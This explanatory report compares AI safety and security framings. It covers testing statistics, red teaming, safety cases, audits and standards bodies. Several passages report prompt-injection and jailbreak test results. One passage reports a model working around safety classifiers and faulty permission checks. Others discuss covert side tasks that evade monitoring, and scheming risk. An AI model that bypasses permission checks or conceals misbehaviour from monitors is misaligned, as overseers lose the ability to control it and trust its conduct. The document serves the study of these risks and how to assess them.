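| A fraudster asks a chatbot for a scam letter and gets one, without any trickery | Safety, because the harm falls on people outside the system | Security, because the misuse is deliberate |
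| A chatbot shows one customer another's records by mistake | Divided: confidentiality is a security property, but there is no attacker | Safety, because nobody intended it |

The clearest disagreement is over the scam letter. Qi and colleagues treat malicious use as a safety problem first, and bring in security when the user starts to attack the guardrail. Lin and colleagues give deliberate misuse as an example of a security threat, but their formal definitions, read strictly, leave plain misuse outside both fields. They define security as preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a fraudster who asks for a letter and receives it has damaged none of these. The harm also isn't unintended, as their definition of safety requires, unless only the developer's intentions count. Their lists of concerns for chatbots don't settle the matter, since they put "inherently harmful instructions"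 under safety and intentional misuse under security.

The intent test works better for people and noise than for software that can plan. Its main attraction is that it is supposed to tell an engineer which tools to use, such as a checksum against noise or a secret key against Eve. Lin and colleagues class the payment agent that tries to get round its manager as a safety problem, because no human attacker is involved, and that label would call for a safety engineer's tools. But if only a checksum protected the manager's approval, a capable agent could alter the approval and recompute the checksum just as Eve could, so the problem needs a security engineer's tools.

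### One filter, two calculations

In a hypothetical example, a company runs a filter meant to stop its chatbot from giving out dangerous instructions, and the filter fails on 1 in 1,000,000 ordinary requests. The chatbot receives 10 million requests a day, so the filter fails accidentally about 10 times a day. A safety engineer can estimate the harm from each failure and decide whether 10 a day is tolerable. If a new version of the filter halves the failure rate, she can expect about five a day.

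A filter that fails once in a million times with ordinary users can fail far more often against an attacker. The rate measures how often ordinary users happen to type something the filter gets wrong, not the chance that any given request will get through. Because software fails systematically, an input that beats the filter once will often beat it again, and an attacker who finds one can repeat it at will. Qi and colleagues write that a failure that happens by accident once in a million times might be "100% exploited" by an attacker.

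An attacker first has to find a way past the filter. Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success and that the attempts are independent. His chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, after 100 attempts and about 95% after 300. If the company improves the filter so that each attempt has only a 0.5% chance, he still has a 39% chance of success within 100 attempts, and the average number he needs rises from 100 to 200. Halving the accident rate prevents half of the accidents, but an attacker can make up for a halved chance by trying twice as often, which may not trouble him much if the attempts are automated.

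Qi and colleagues express the difference as two optimisation problems, where *L(θ, x)* is the harm that results when a system with settings *θ* receives the input *x*.

- **Risk minimisation:** choose *θ* to make the average of *L(θ, x)* as small as possible, for inputs drawn from an expected mix *D*.
- **Minimax:** choose *θ* to make the largest value of *L(θ, x)* as small as possible, for all the inputs *S* that an attacker could send.

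A rare input barely affects the average, but it can determine the maximum if its result is bad enough. Safety researchers therefore tend to collect a large, realistic sample of inputs and report a rate, while security researchers look for a single input that breaks the system. Qi and colleagues observe that one successful attack is often enough to discredit a proposed defence.

Neither approach is complete. An average is only as accurate as the mix of uses it assumes, and a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious mix, since people use it for homework, legal questions and loneliness. Khlaaf therefore wants assessors to specify an "operational design domain", a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system is meant to work. A car shown to be safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. Worst-case search is incomplete because there are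 too many possible inputs to try them all.

The two aims can also conflict. Engineers can train a model on hostile inputs to make it harder to fool, but Qi and colleagues cite evidence that this can make it less accurate on ordinary ones. Conversely, a watermark, a hidden signal that identifies text or images as machine-made, fails by worst-case standards because somebody determined to remove it may well succeed. It can still help the many readers who encounter machine-made text that nobody has tried to disguise.

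### Averages and worst cases in current tests

Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 include both kinds of measurement. The average-case kind is behavioural evaluation, in which testers give a model a fixed set of inputs and score what it does. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in seven languages across 16 areas of its policy. The model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of them without extra instructions, and to 99.53% with the instructions Anthropic uses on its website. Anthropic also measured how often the model refused acceptable requests, which came to 0% and 0.34%. A search for successful attacks alone would miss this second kind of failure, because a chatbot that refused everything would be secure against jailbreaks but useless.

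Tests of prompt injection come closer to worst-case search. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads while working for someone else. A benchmark from the testing company Gray Swan reuses 1,804 attacks that people submitted to public competitions. Against Fable 5.1, an attacker had a 0.1% chance of success with one attempt and a 1.0% chance with 15. For coding tasks alone, the chance with 15 attempts was 0.3%.

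Gray Swan also ran Shade, an automated attacker that adapts and had already practised on the same 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. In this test, Shade made 200 attempts at each scenario. It succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. When Anthropic switched on additional detectors for planted instructions, Shade succeeded in 2.05% of attempts and at least once in 18 scenarios.

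A buyer could draw very different conclusions from 0.3% and 31 out of 40. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". But it describes the conditions of the adaptive test as deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the exact setting in advance and risk detection if they keep trying. The adaptive result therefore doesn't predict how often customers will suffer an attack.

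The choice of measure can change how models compare. On the adaptive test, attacks on Claude Opus 5 with its reasoning switched on succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and in 27 of 40 scenarios. The success rate per attempt was about three and a half times as high for Fable 5.1, but the number of scenarios broken was similar for both models.

These results also show where the filter example is too simple. If every attempt on Fable 5.1 had an independent 9.26% chance of success, a scenario would have less than one chance in 100 million of surviving all 200 attempts, but nine of the 40 did. VentureBeat reported a similar pattern for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th, whereas independent attempts would almost certainly have succeeded within 30. Weaknesses evidently cluster, so attacks succeed quickly on some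 tasks and fail repeatedly on others. An engineer who knows only the average success rate can't tell which tasks to keep away from the agent.

### Penetration tests and two kinds of red team

Security specialists had their own tests long before chatbots. In a penetration test, a company hires people to break into a particular system and report the holes they find. A cyber red team goes further by imitating a realistic opponent with a goal, and may use deception or physically enter the building as well as attack the software. According to Khlaaf, the purpose is to find out whether an organisation can detect and respond to an attack.

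Suppose a bank has a customer service chatbot. Three teams could do excellent work testing it without finding the same problem. Penetration testers might report that the chatbot's server is missing an update. A cyber red team might try to reach customers' accounts by any route the agreed rules allow, and see whether anyone at the bank notices. An AI red team would probably talk to the chatbot and try to make it say something abusive, dangerous or false.

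Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the term "red teaming" to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. The US National Security Agency brought the practice to computer security in the 1980s. Few AI researchers had heard of red teaming when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but less than a year later the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

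By then the meaning of red teaming had shifted. Khlaaf complains that AI developers use the term for probing a language model for harmful outputs and then updating the model. This explores what harm the model might do, which is a safety question, and doesn't measure how ready anyone is for an attack. Khlaaf would call it boundary testing or stress testing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly finds the AI definition "fuzzier" than the one in cybersecurity. Practitioners interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) also disagreed. A risk management expert compared red teaming to online content moderation, while people at firms that do it under contract described it as simulating an adversary.

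Majumdar and colleagues think both groups have narrowed the original idea of red teaming. They see it as an exercise in critical thinking that should begin before anyone builds the system, with questions such as whether the problem needs AI at all. That would involve lawyers, managers and ethicists as well as hackers. It would also make the term so broad that a customer who read "we red-teamed this product" would learn even less than now.

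The two groups rarely do each other's work. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. None of the AI papers reported scanning the wider system for weaknesses or exploiting its ordinary software, though published papers may not reflect what companies do in private. This division matters because, as Sinha and colleagues point out, an attacker doesn't care whether the weakest point is in the model or the software around it.

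They also criticise AI red teams for seldom stating a realistic threat model. In CSET's example of a bank, a tester who carries lockpicks can learn about the doors, but the lockpicks may make employees suspicious and spoil a test of whether they fall for a plausible story. If the tools don't match the attack the bank fears, the bank can pass the test and be no safer from that attack.

Sinha and colleagues would therefore make AI red teaming a specialised branch of cyber red teaming, with agreed rules of engagement and an established way to report findings. Opponents reply that AI differs too much from other software, and that cybersecurity's habits could impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. They have a point about repairs, since programmers can often fix a conventional vulnerability with a small code change, while researchers have studied adversarial examples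 for over a decade without finding a general fix. Sinha and colleagues answer that security engineers already use several layers of defence to manage some flaws they can't remove, such as Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors. If so, cybersecurity has relevant experience, though it would still need people who understand AI models.

Some recent tests combine the two approaches. Anthropic hired outside red teams to get past Fable 5.1's safeguards against cyberattacks. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to produce working exploits for publicly known vulnerabilities. It did not get one from Fable 5.1 alone, although four sessions produced an exploit with help from a second, less capable model. This is closer to a security test than to a search for offensive remarks, and it also concerns harm outside the system.

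Misaligned models are harder to test in either way. Anthropic monitors its models' behavior inside the company, and found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task, and the monitoring found no malicious acts or long-term deception. This average rate is reassuring, but if the model produced 10 million completions a day, it would allow for nearly 1,000 cases daily. An engineer also can't learn much from an average about a model that behaves well only while somebody is watching.

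Anthropic tests what a model can do as well as how it behaves, including whether it can complete a covert side task without detection. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models the company had tested at this, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A low rate of observed misbehaviour in a capable model has to be read together with its skill at concealment, because the model may be hiding some of its misbehaviour.

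## What counts as assurance, and why do assurance engineers dispute frontier AI safety cases?

Engineers use "assurance" to mean the work of explaining what a test result shows, for which use, and how confident anyone can be in it. A buyer needs this explanation as well as the result to judge whether a system is safe enough to use. Other people use the word for different things.

Engineers use "assurance" to mean an argued case, while auditors use it for something closer to an attestation, in which an independent person examines a company's records or procedures and signs a report on whether they meet a standard. Ministers and investors also use the word for the industry that sells testing, certification and the tools for both. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that projections for the global market run as high as $276 billion a year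 by 2030, and attributes 12,500 jobs to the British part of it.

A company can buy one kind of assurance without the others. If it pays a testing firm to attempt a thousand jailbreaks, it is a customer of the assurance industry. An auditor would count the work as assurance only if the firm is independent and judges the results against a standard set beforehand. For an engineer, somebody must explain which claim the attempts support and what could still make that claim false.

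In accounting, an audit checks whether a firm's statements are accurate, while assurance also examines the processes behind the records, according to Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026). They apply this distinction to AI: audits judge a system's results, mostly after release, and tend to be punitive, whereas assurance runs throughout the system's life and helps its developers improve it. They acknowledge that other researchers call all of this auditing. Their own method scores a system against a rubric of good practice, so even what they call assurance differs from an engineer's argued case.

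### How a safety case works

The safety case entered formal use in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Aircraft makers, car makers and hospitals adopted it later, and British regulations of 1992 require one for offshore energy installations. In this tradition, a regulator sets a goal and the operator has to argue that a particular plant meets it. Detailed rules would be easier to check, but they might not suit a plant their writers had not foreseen.

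*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three building blocks of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a system. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes facts, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons that would undermine the claim if they were true.

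Zhao's automated vehicle shows how these fit together. Zhao supplies the claim and the defeater, and the two steps between them are an illustration.

- **Claim:** the vehicle has a countermeasure for every hazardous scenario that its makers have identified.
- **Argument:** the makers searched for hazards by a systematic method, took each one in turn and showed that its countermeasure works, so nothing on the list remains open.
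- **Evidence:** the list of hazards, the design documents and the test results for each countermeasure.
- **Defeater:** an attacker could get past the signature check on software updates and install a version that changes a threshold in the vehicle's perception.

The threshold might be the confidence score at which the software treats a shape as a pedestrian and brakes the car. If the attacker raises it from 50% to 99%, the brakes still work and "pedestrian in the road" is still on the list of hazards, but the car now fails to stop for many pedestrians. The test results are still accurate for the software the makers tested, but the car is now running an altered version.

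The makers could answer the defeater by showing that it is false, changing the vehicle or narrowing their claim. Here they would probably add a claim that the vehicle runs only software they have approved. Zhao would expect them to support it with a threat model, evidence that the signature check works, and controls on the supply chain. A reviewer might then point out that someone who stole the makers' secret signing key could sign malicious software that the check would accept. The process continues until the reviewers find the remaining doubts acceptable. By then, security engineers have supplied much of the evidence in this safety case.

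The method can also fail. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety", from Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a British military aircraft in Afghanistan, for a safety case that merely rubber-stamps a decision. Such a document can contain all the expected claims, arguments and evidence even though nobody looked very hard for defeaters.

### How many clean tests would be enough?

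Take again the filter that fails on 1 in 1,000,000 ordinary requests, and suppose that its makers want to support this figure by testing. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a small *p* this is very close to *e*^(−*pn*). An engineer can then ask how high *p* could be before a perfect run would be surprising, in the sense of having less than a 5% chance. Setting *e*^(−*pn*) equal to 0.05 gives *pn* ≈ 3, or

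*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. To bring that bound down to one in a million, developers need about 3 million tests without a failure.

A filter twice as bad as its makers say would still have a 14% chance of passing one million tests without a failure, and one three times as bad would have a 5% chance. A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the makers would need about 4.7 million tests with no other failure.

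These numbers are manageable for a chatbot, since a service with 10 million requests a day receives 3 million in about seven hours. But to support a claim that an aircraft has a critical failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by testing alone, engineers would need 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years. They therefore also have to rely on arguments about how they designed and built the aircraft.

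The bound also requires independent tests, and 3 million rewordings of a thousand requests are not independent. A person or program has to recognise each failure, and if the checker misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. Most importantly, the tests have to resemble real use.

An attacker can choose requests unlike those in the tests. Suppose a string of forty unusual characters always gets dangerous instructions past the filter. Ordinary users would probably never type it, so the makers would learn nothing about it from 3 million clean tests. The bound would still be correct for ordinary requests, but it would not apply to an attacker who had found the string.

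Khlaaf objects more generally to assessing software as if it failed at random. This objection only partly applies to the 3/*n* bound, because the randomness is in which requests arrive, not in the filter. But Khlaaf is right that a failure rate reveals little about the design mistakes that cause the failures. For conventional software, safety engineers therefore set a target for how reliable a safety function must be, and use more rigorous development techniques for stricter targets. Many of those techniques don't transfer to machine learning because, as Khlaaf puts it, a model's design determines how it learns, but not what it will learn.

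### Deciding first where the system will work

To check that tests resemble real use, assessors first need the operational design domain that Khlaaf asks for. Aviation regulators approve a particular design against particular requirements, and have no standard test for a generic vehicle that could be a glider or a helicopter. Khlaaf considers it equally unproductive to start with a general-purpose model and try to evaluate it for every conceivable task.

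The alternative is a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Khlaaf describes each use under five headings: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as race or disability, and the assets at stake. Assessors work through combinations of these and list the hazards. For a medical application, they might consider race and training data together and find that a skin cancer classifier trained on too few pictures of dark skin could label a cancer harmless. They rate each hazard by likelihood and severity, choose a remedy, and then rate the hazard again.

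The likelihoods are the weak point, as Khlaaf acknowledges, because nobody yet has a good way to estimate them for AI. The operating conditions can also be hard to enforce. A self-driving car can disable its self-driving mode in a snowstorm, but the developer of a general chatbot can't easily stop a user who came for homework help from asking about explosives. Khlaaf's method therefore suits a company that uses AI for one job, such as paying suppliers, better than it suits the developer of the underlying model. That developer has some reason to start from what anyone could do with the model.

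### The dispute over frontier safety cases

Two papers from 2024 set the direction for much of the work on safety cases for frontier AI. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers argue that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommended such cases both for companies that regulate themselves and for governments. Both cite the method's record in other industries. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and Britain's AI Security Institute has adopted them as a research agenda.

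Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think these authors have borrowed the name "safety case" without enough of the method. If the reason for using safety cases is that they have worked for reactors and aircraft, that reason no longer holds when the new version leaves out what made the old one work.

Their main objection is that frontier safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a model. Clymer and colleagues write that they "specifically focus on deployment decisions", but add that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about training. In safety engineering, a safety case covers a system from development until it goes out of use. An aircraft engine is safe because of careful decisions throughout its design, and its test results are only part of the argument. A comparable case for a model might cover whether the developer filtered dangerous material out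 of the training data, or whether managers considered the risks of a new design whose reasoning would be harder to read.

Hilton and colleagues, at the AI Security Institute, say more about development in a 2025 paper. But Feakins and colleagues, at York, say the paper implies that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems. They think the reverse is more plausible, because a powerful model that nobody understands well depends more on the people in charge of it.

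Feakins and colleagues also find evidence used in place of argument. Their example is a 2024 template by Goemans and colleagues for showing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities, in which the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence. Suppose the evidence is that the model failed fifty hacking tasks. The safety case would still need an argument for why a model that failed those tasks could not invent a new attack. The reasons might be that the tasks were easier than a real attack, the testers tried hard to get the best out of the model, and the model had no reason to hold back. A reviewer could challenge each of these reasons, but if the claim rests directly on the test results, the reviewer may not notice that the argument is missing. This is a good objection to that template, though one faulty step doesn't show that the whole literature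 makes the same mistake.

The third complaint concerns methods that safety engineers have already tried or rejected. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. That last point weakens the objection, because even if the ministry was right to reject a replacement, reviewers might still benefit from reading both, as a jury benefits from hearing both sides.

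They are also uneasy about the phrase "national security safety case", from a 2025 paper by Alejandro Ortega, because engineers have traditionally kept safety cases and security cases separate. Zhao's vehicle example suggests that the two need to be connected, whatever the document is called.

Assurance engineers also dispute what belongs in a safety case. Clymer and colleagues limit theirs to catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the harm reaches that threshold. In ordinary safety engineering it would be a hazard from the start, and the size of the possible harm would affect how much effort it deserved. The ordinary approach has a practical advantage, since a fault that causes small losses today may be the first sign of one that could cause large losses later.

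The York researchers' own methods are hard to apply to the most severe harms. British regulators expect companies to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than the risk it removes. If the possible harm is human extinction and it counts as infinitely severe, no precaution is too expensive. Feakins and colleagues recognise this problem and say that the principle eases it, but the comparison requires a finite value for extinction, and safety engineering has no established way to set one.

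### What the frontier authors could say in reply

Much of the best defence comes from Lee and colleagues, though they aren't defending these papers specifically. A traditional safety case assumes that engineers specified the system, know how its parts fail, and can keep the design fixed after approval. Developers of a large AI model find out what it can do after they have trained it. There is often no agreed right answer to test against, so evaluators may only be able to show that the model is no worse than what people used before. A supplier may also change a model without telling the companies that build products on it. On this view, frontier authors rely so heavily on late testing because that is when developers learn most about the model.

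Some claims also depend very little on a model's history. If good tests show that a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, reviewers may not need to know much about how it was trained. Such inability arguments, as frontier authors call them, were a sensible place to begin.

Arguments that a model lacks a dangerous ability become less useful as models improve. Anthropic, for example, could no longer make this argument about Mythos 5.1 and known biological weapons. A developer must then argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model won't misuse its abilities, and both claims depend on how the company trained and controls the model. The defence from Lee and colleagues also has a limit, because the safety case for a model that keeps changing after release must change too. They therefore propose linking its claims to live measurements, which is close to what the York researchers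 want. AI's novelty justifies extra testing, but a safety case should still cover the rest of the system's life.

### Would a better safety case change what a company does?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has doubts about safety cases that better engineering would not remove. In *Focus transparency on risk reports not safety cases* (2025), he argues that people who have to write a safety case start looking for reasons why the model is safe. He also argues that their company will want the document to make it look good, and would very likely carry on even if they couldn't write a convincing one. Greenblatt would prefer a risk report that collects the evidence on both sides, including incidents, broken commitments and risks that nobody can rule out. Outside experts would comment on the report and check what the company had blacked out.

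Feakins and colleagues take this as support for their view, because a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. They answer only part of the objection, because a company that starts its safety case earlier still employs the people who write it.

Greenblatt gives the strongest argument against his own position. When evidence is scarce and companies can avoid looking for more, a report that finds no compelling evidence of danger sounds like permission to proceed, whereas a finding that the company can't show its model is safe sounds like a reason to stop. He agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, and he would let them include an attempted safety case in the risk report for others to criticise. He mainly doubts that a poor safety case would lead anyone to act.

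In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, Greenblatt says a company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe over its lifetime should be below 0.25%. He gives companies less than a 20% chance of meeting this demanding standard if they build AI that outperforms top human experts within four years. One obstacle is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own. Even with unusually favorable evidence, he might still put the chance of scheming at 3%, and the company would need further safeguards or evidence to cut the risk by a factor of 12 or 13. These figures are personal judgments, but much of the gap would remain even for a reader who was several times more optimistic.

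The other obstacle is theft. A high-assurance safety case would have to show that the company could protect the model's weights from the world's most capable governments, because a thief could run the model without the company's safeguards. Even if the company had excellent evidence about how the model behaves under its own control, a theft would defeat the safety claim, much as the false update does for Zhao's vehicle.

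Greenblatt doesn't expect any company that can't make a safety case to pause on its own. He thinks a relatively responsible company often shouldn't, since it could use its models to reduce the danger from less careful rivals. He also expects those rivals to reason the same way about themselves. If so, someone outside the company would need to be able to act on the safety case.

### Outside auditors in late 2026

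Britain has tried to increase its supply of independent assessors. The government's 2025 assurance roadmap aimed to make assurance more of a profession. It estimated that the domestic industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support, part of which comes from an innovation fund. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the AI Security Institute to help write requirements for firms that assess sensitive systems, and the national accreditation service, UKAS, to certify firms that meet them. Assessors also need access to models, but the institute has no legal power to make companies share them. In the autumn of 2026, it lost early access to new American models for 17 days at the White House's request.

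Six AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with US President Trump in September 2026 that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and the White House said the auditors would "monitor model safety", according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies therefore have to choose their auditors before the standards for internal controls, which the auditors might use, are due in January.

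Illinois has gone further by requiring audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, applies to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, each must pay for an annual audit by an independent third party. Advocates had wanted the same rule in California and New York, but neither state kept it in its final law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

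The lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe the audit in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the Act and whether its internal controls are good enough to keep it compliant. In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain each departure and recommend improvements. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state. A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

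### What claim would the auditors test?

An engineer reading these plans would want to know which claim each kind of assessment supports.

| Assessment | Claim it tests | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | The developer has substantially complied with the Act | Whether the developer's own limits on risk are strict enough |
| Audit under the White House accord | Probably that the company's controls meet the standards due in January | Whether those controls make its models safe |
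| Proposed British certification | A testing firm is competent | Whether a particular system it tests is safe |
| Engineer's safety case | A system is acceptably safe for a stated use | Whether the reviewers missed a defeater |

The Illinois audit is the most definite of the three new proposals. Under the Act, a developer publishes a framework with the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the measures it will take. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the audit as a move from asking companies to document their processes to making them show that the processes work as intended. This is a real improvement on taking a company's word for it, but it leaves open whether a process that works as intended also makes a model safe. Kim and colleagues, whose method checks both process and results, say they have not tried to prove that one causes the other.

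Suppose the filter's makers fell under the Illinois law, and their framework promised that they would run a million test requests before each release and release nothing that failed any of them. An auditor who checked the records and found that they had kept both promises would be right to report full compliance. But passing a million tests only supports the claim that the filter fails no more than three times in a million, which could still mean 30 failures a day on 10 million daily requests. The tests also don't show whether an attacker could get past the filter with the right forty characters.

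An audit could cover these problems if the framework committed the company to producing a safety case and the auditor had to judge the argument as well as the records. Auditors would need an unusual mix of skills to do this. Levi and colleagues report that the Act requires them to have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. They will also have to assess how a developer protects unreleased weights from theft, which is a job for a security specialist.

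## Which standards bodies and laws handle AI under each word?

Auditors often check a company's controls against a published standard. To write a standard, national standards bodies nominate experts to a committee, the experts draft a text, and the member countries vote on it. Companies can usually ignore the standard unless a law, a regulator or a customer requires it. Each committee works within a written scope, and if that scope covers safety but excludes attacks, the people who know most about attacks may never join.

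### One car and three standards

Suppose a car uses a camera and a machine-learning model to detect pedestrians and brake for them. On a wet evening it drives towards a woman crossing the road and doesn't slow down. There are at least three possible reasons:

- **A fault:** a memory chip has failed and corrupted the camera's picture.
- **Limited performance:** everything works as designed, but the woman is behind a large umbrella, and the model learned from pictures that included very few umbrellas.
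- **An attack:** somebody has installed altered software, as in Zhao's example, and the car now ignores any shape it isn't almost certain about.

The car industry has separate standards for the same danger, depending on its cause. A table in ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), assigns faults to the ISO 26262 series, limited performance to ISO 21448 itself, and attacks on security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434.

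Engineers who follow ISO 26262 list the hazards that a malfunction could cause and set a safety goal for each. They then look for hardware failures and design faults that could violate the goal. For the broken chip, they might add a check that detects corrupted pictures and makes the car rely on its radar. Under ISO/SAE 21434, they would ask who might tamper with the software and how, and might protect the updates with a digital signature. Neither precaution helps the woman with the umbrella, because in her case nothing has broken and nobody has attacked the car.

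In the same table, ISO lists weather as an outside cause of hazards and assigns it to safety standards. This makes the hailstorm a safety problem, as most people would expect, whereas the direction test classed it as a security problem.

### Why car makers needed ISO 21448

ISO 26262 rests on the assumption that a car is safe if it does what its designers intended. That is reasonable for a brake pedal, because engineers can write down fairly completely what it should do. But nobody can write down what every pedestrian looks like, so a detection model can pass every check for faults and still miss people.

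ISO calls this a functional insufficiency. The specification was insufficient if the designers never considered people behind umbrellas, and the performance was insufficient if they did but the camera and model can't detect them reliably.

ISO acknowledges that the insufficiencies covered by ISO 21448 could be interpreted as systematic faults, meaning mistakes in the design, but it gives them a separate standard because the remedies differ. A backup computer protects against a broken chip, but if it runs the same model, it will make the same mistakes. ISO 21448 instead has engineers improve the sensors or the model, restrict where the function operates, hand control back to the driver, or make foreseeable misuse harder.

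The method sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. The engineers can test a known hazard, such as "pedestrian behind umbrella", and reduce the risk. It is harder to find hazardous scenarios that nobody has listed, which they do through long road trials, simulation and monitoring after the car goes on sale. To show that the car dangerously fails to detect a pedestrian less than once in 10 million kilometres, the makers would need about 30 million kilometres without such a failure, by the same reasoning as the 3/*n* bound for the chatbot filter. Those kilometres would have to include a realistic amount of rain.

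ISO published a provisional version of ISO 21448 in 2019, eight years after the first edition of ISO 26262, and the full standard in June 2022. The full standard covers all levels of driving automation and adds a chapter on what manufacturers should do once customers are using the function. ISO now lists it as due for revision.

This example is encouraging because engineers noticed a kind of harm that their main safety standard didn't address, named it and wrote a method for it. But the gap was between two kinds of accident within safety, so they could close it without merging two professions.

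The new standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road, but excludes cybersecurity threats and "feature abuse", which means deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. Some cases are hard to classify. For example, a driver might hang a weight on the steering wheel so that the sensor registers a hand. One engineer could reasonably call this misuse because car makers can easily foresee it, another could call it feature abuse because the driver does it on purpose, and a third could call it an attack on a vulnerability because it defeats a safeguard.

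### A further document for AI in cars

In December 2024 ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800). It adapts ISO 26262 for AI systems that malfunction and extends ISO 21448 for AI systems that aren't good enough at their task. It also covers some AI that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance and doesn't need to perceive the road.

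This scheme has no equivalent place for attacks. The introduction's table of related publications on AI safety includes no security standards. A car maker can still apply ISO/SAE 21434 to the same model, but has to work out for itself how the two sets of evidence fit together.

ISO/PAS 8800 relies more on assurance. ISO judged that AI was too varied and changing too quickly for detailed requirements to suit every product. Engineers must instead argue, with evidence, that the AI in their particular vehicle is safe, and re-evaluate that argument periodically while the vehicle is in use. Feakins and colleagues want developers of frontier models to do something similar. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, little more than a year after publishing it.

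One ISO subcommittee, which covers the electrical and electronic parts of road vehicles, wrote all of these documents. It wrote ISO/SAE 21434 with the American engineering society SAE. So even engineers in the same subcommittee can keep safety and security in separate documents.

### Six bodies and their limits

Outside the car industry, the work is divided between committees as well as documents. ISO and the IEC share a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittees include SC 42 for AI and SC 27 for security. The IEC has its own subcommittee, SC 65A, for functional safety. The table lists these subcommittees with two European bodies and an American agency.

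| Body | Remit | Main AI documents in late 2026 | Outside its scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | AI in general, and guidance for other committees that deal with it | ISO/IEC 22989 on terms, 23894 on risk management, 42001 on management systems | General security standards, which it leaves to other committees |
| SC 27 | Information security, cybersecurity and privacy | ISO/IEC 27090 on security threats to AI | Harm that involves no security threat |
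| SC 65A | Functional safety in industry | IEC 61508, third edition, awaiting publication; ISO/IEC TS 22440, in draft | Detailed measures against attackers |
| ETSI's committee on securing AI | Security of AI systems | EN 304 223 on baseline security requirements | Accidents with no security weakness behind them |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | European AI standards, including those that support the EU AI Act | Standards on risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which have a separate code |
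| NIST | Measurement and technical guidance for the United States | AI Risk Management Framework | Binding rules for companies |

SC 42, which ISO and the IEC set up in 2017, has the broadest remit of the six. However, its chairman, Wael Diab, has said that other JTC 1 committees write the shared standards in some areas, including security. For example, a company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 sets up policies and responsibilities for managing AI, but has to look elsewhere for detailed advice on stopping an intruder.

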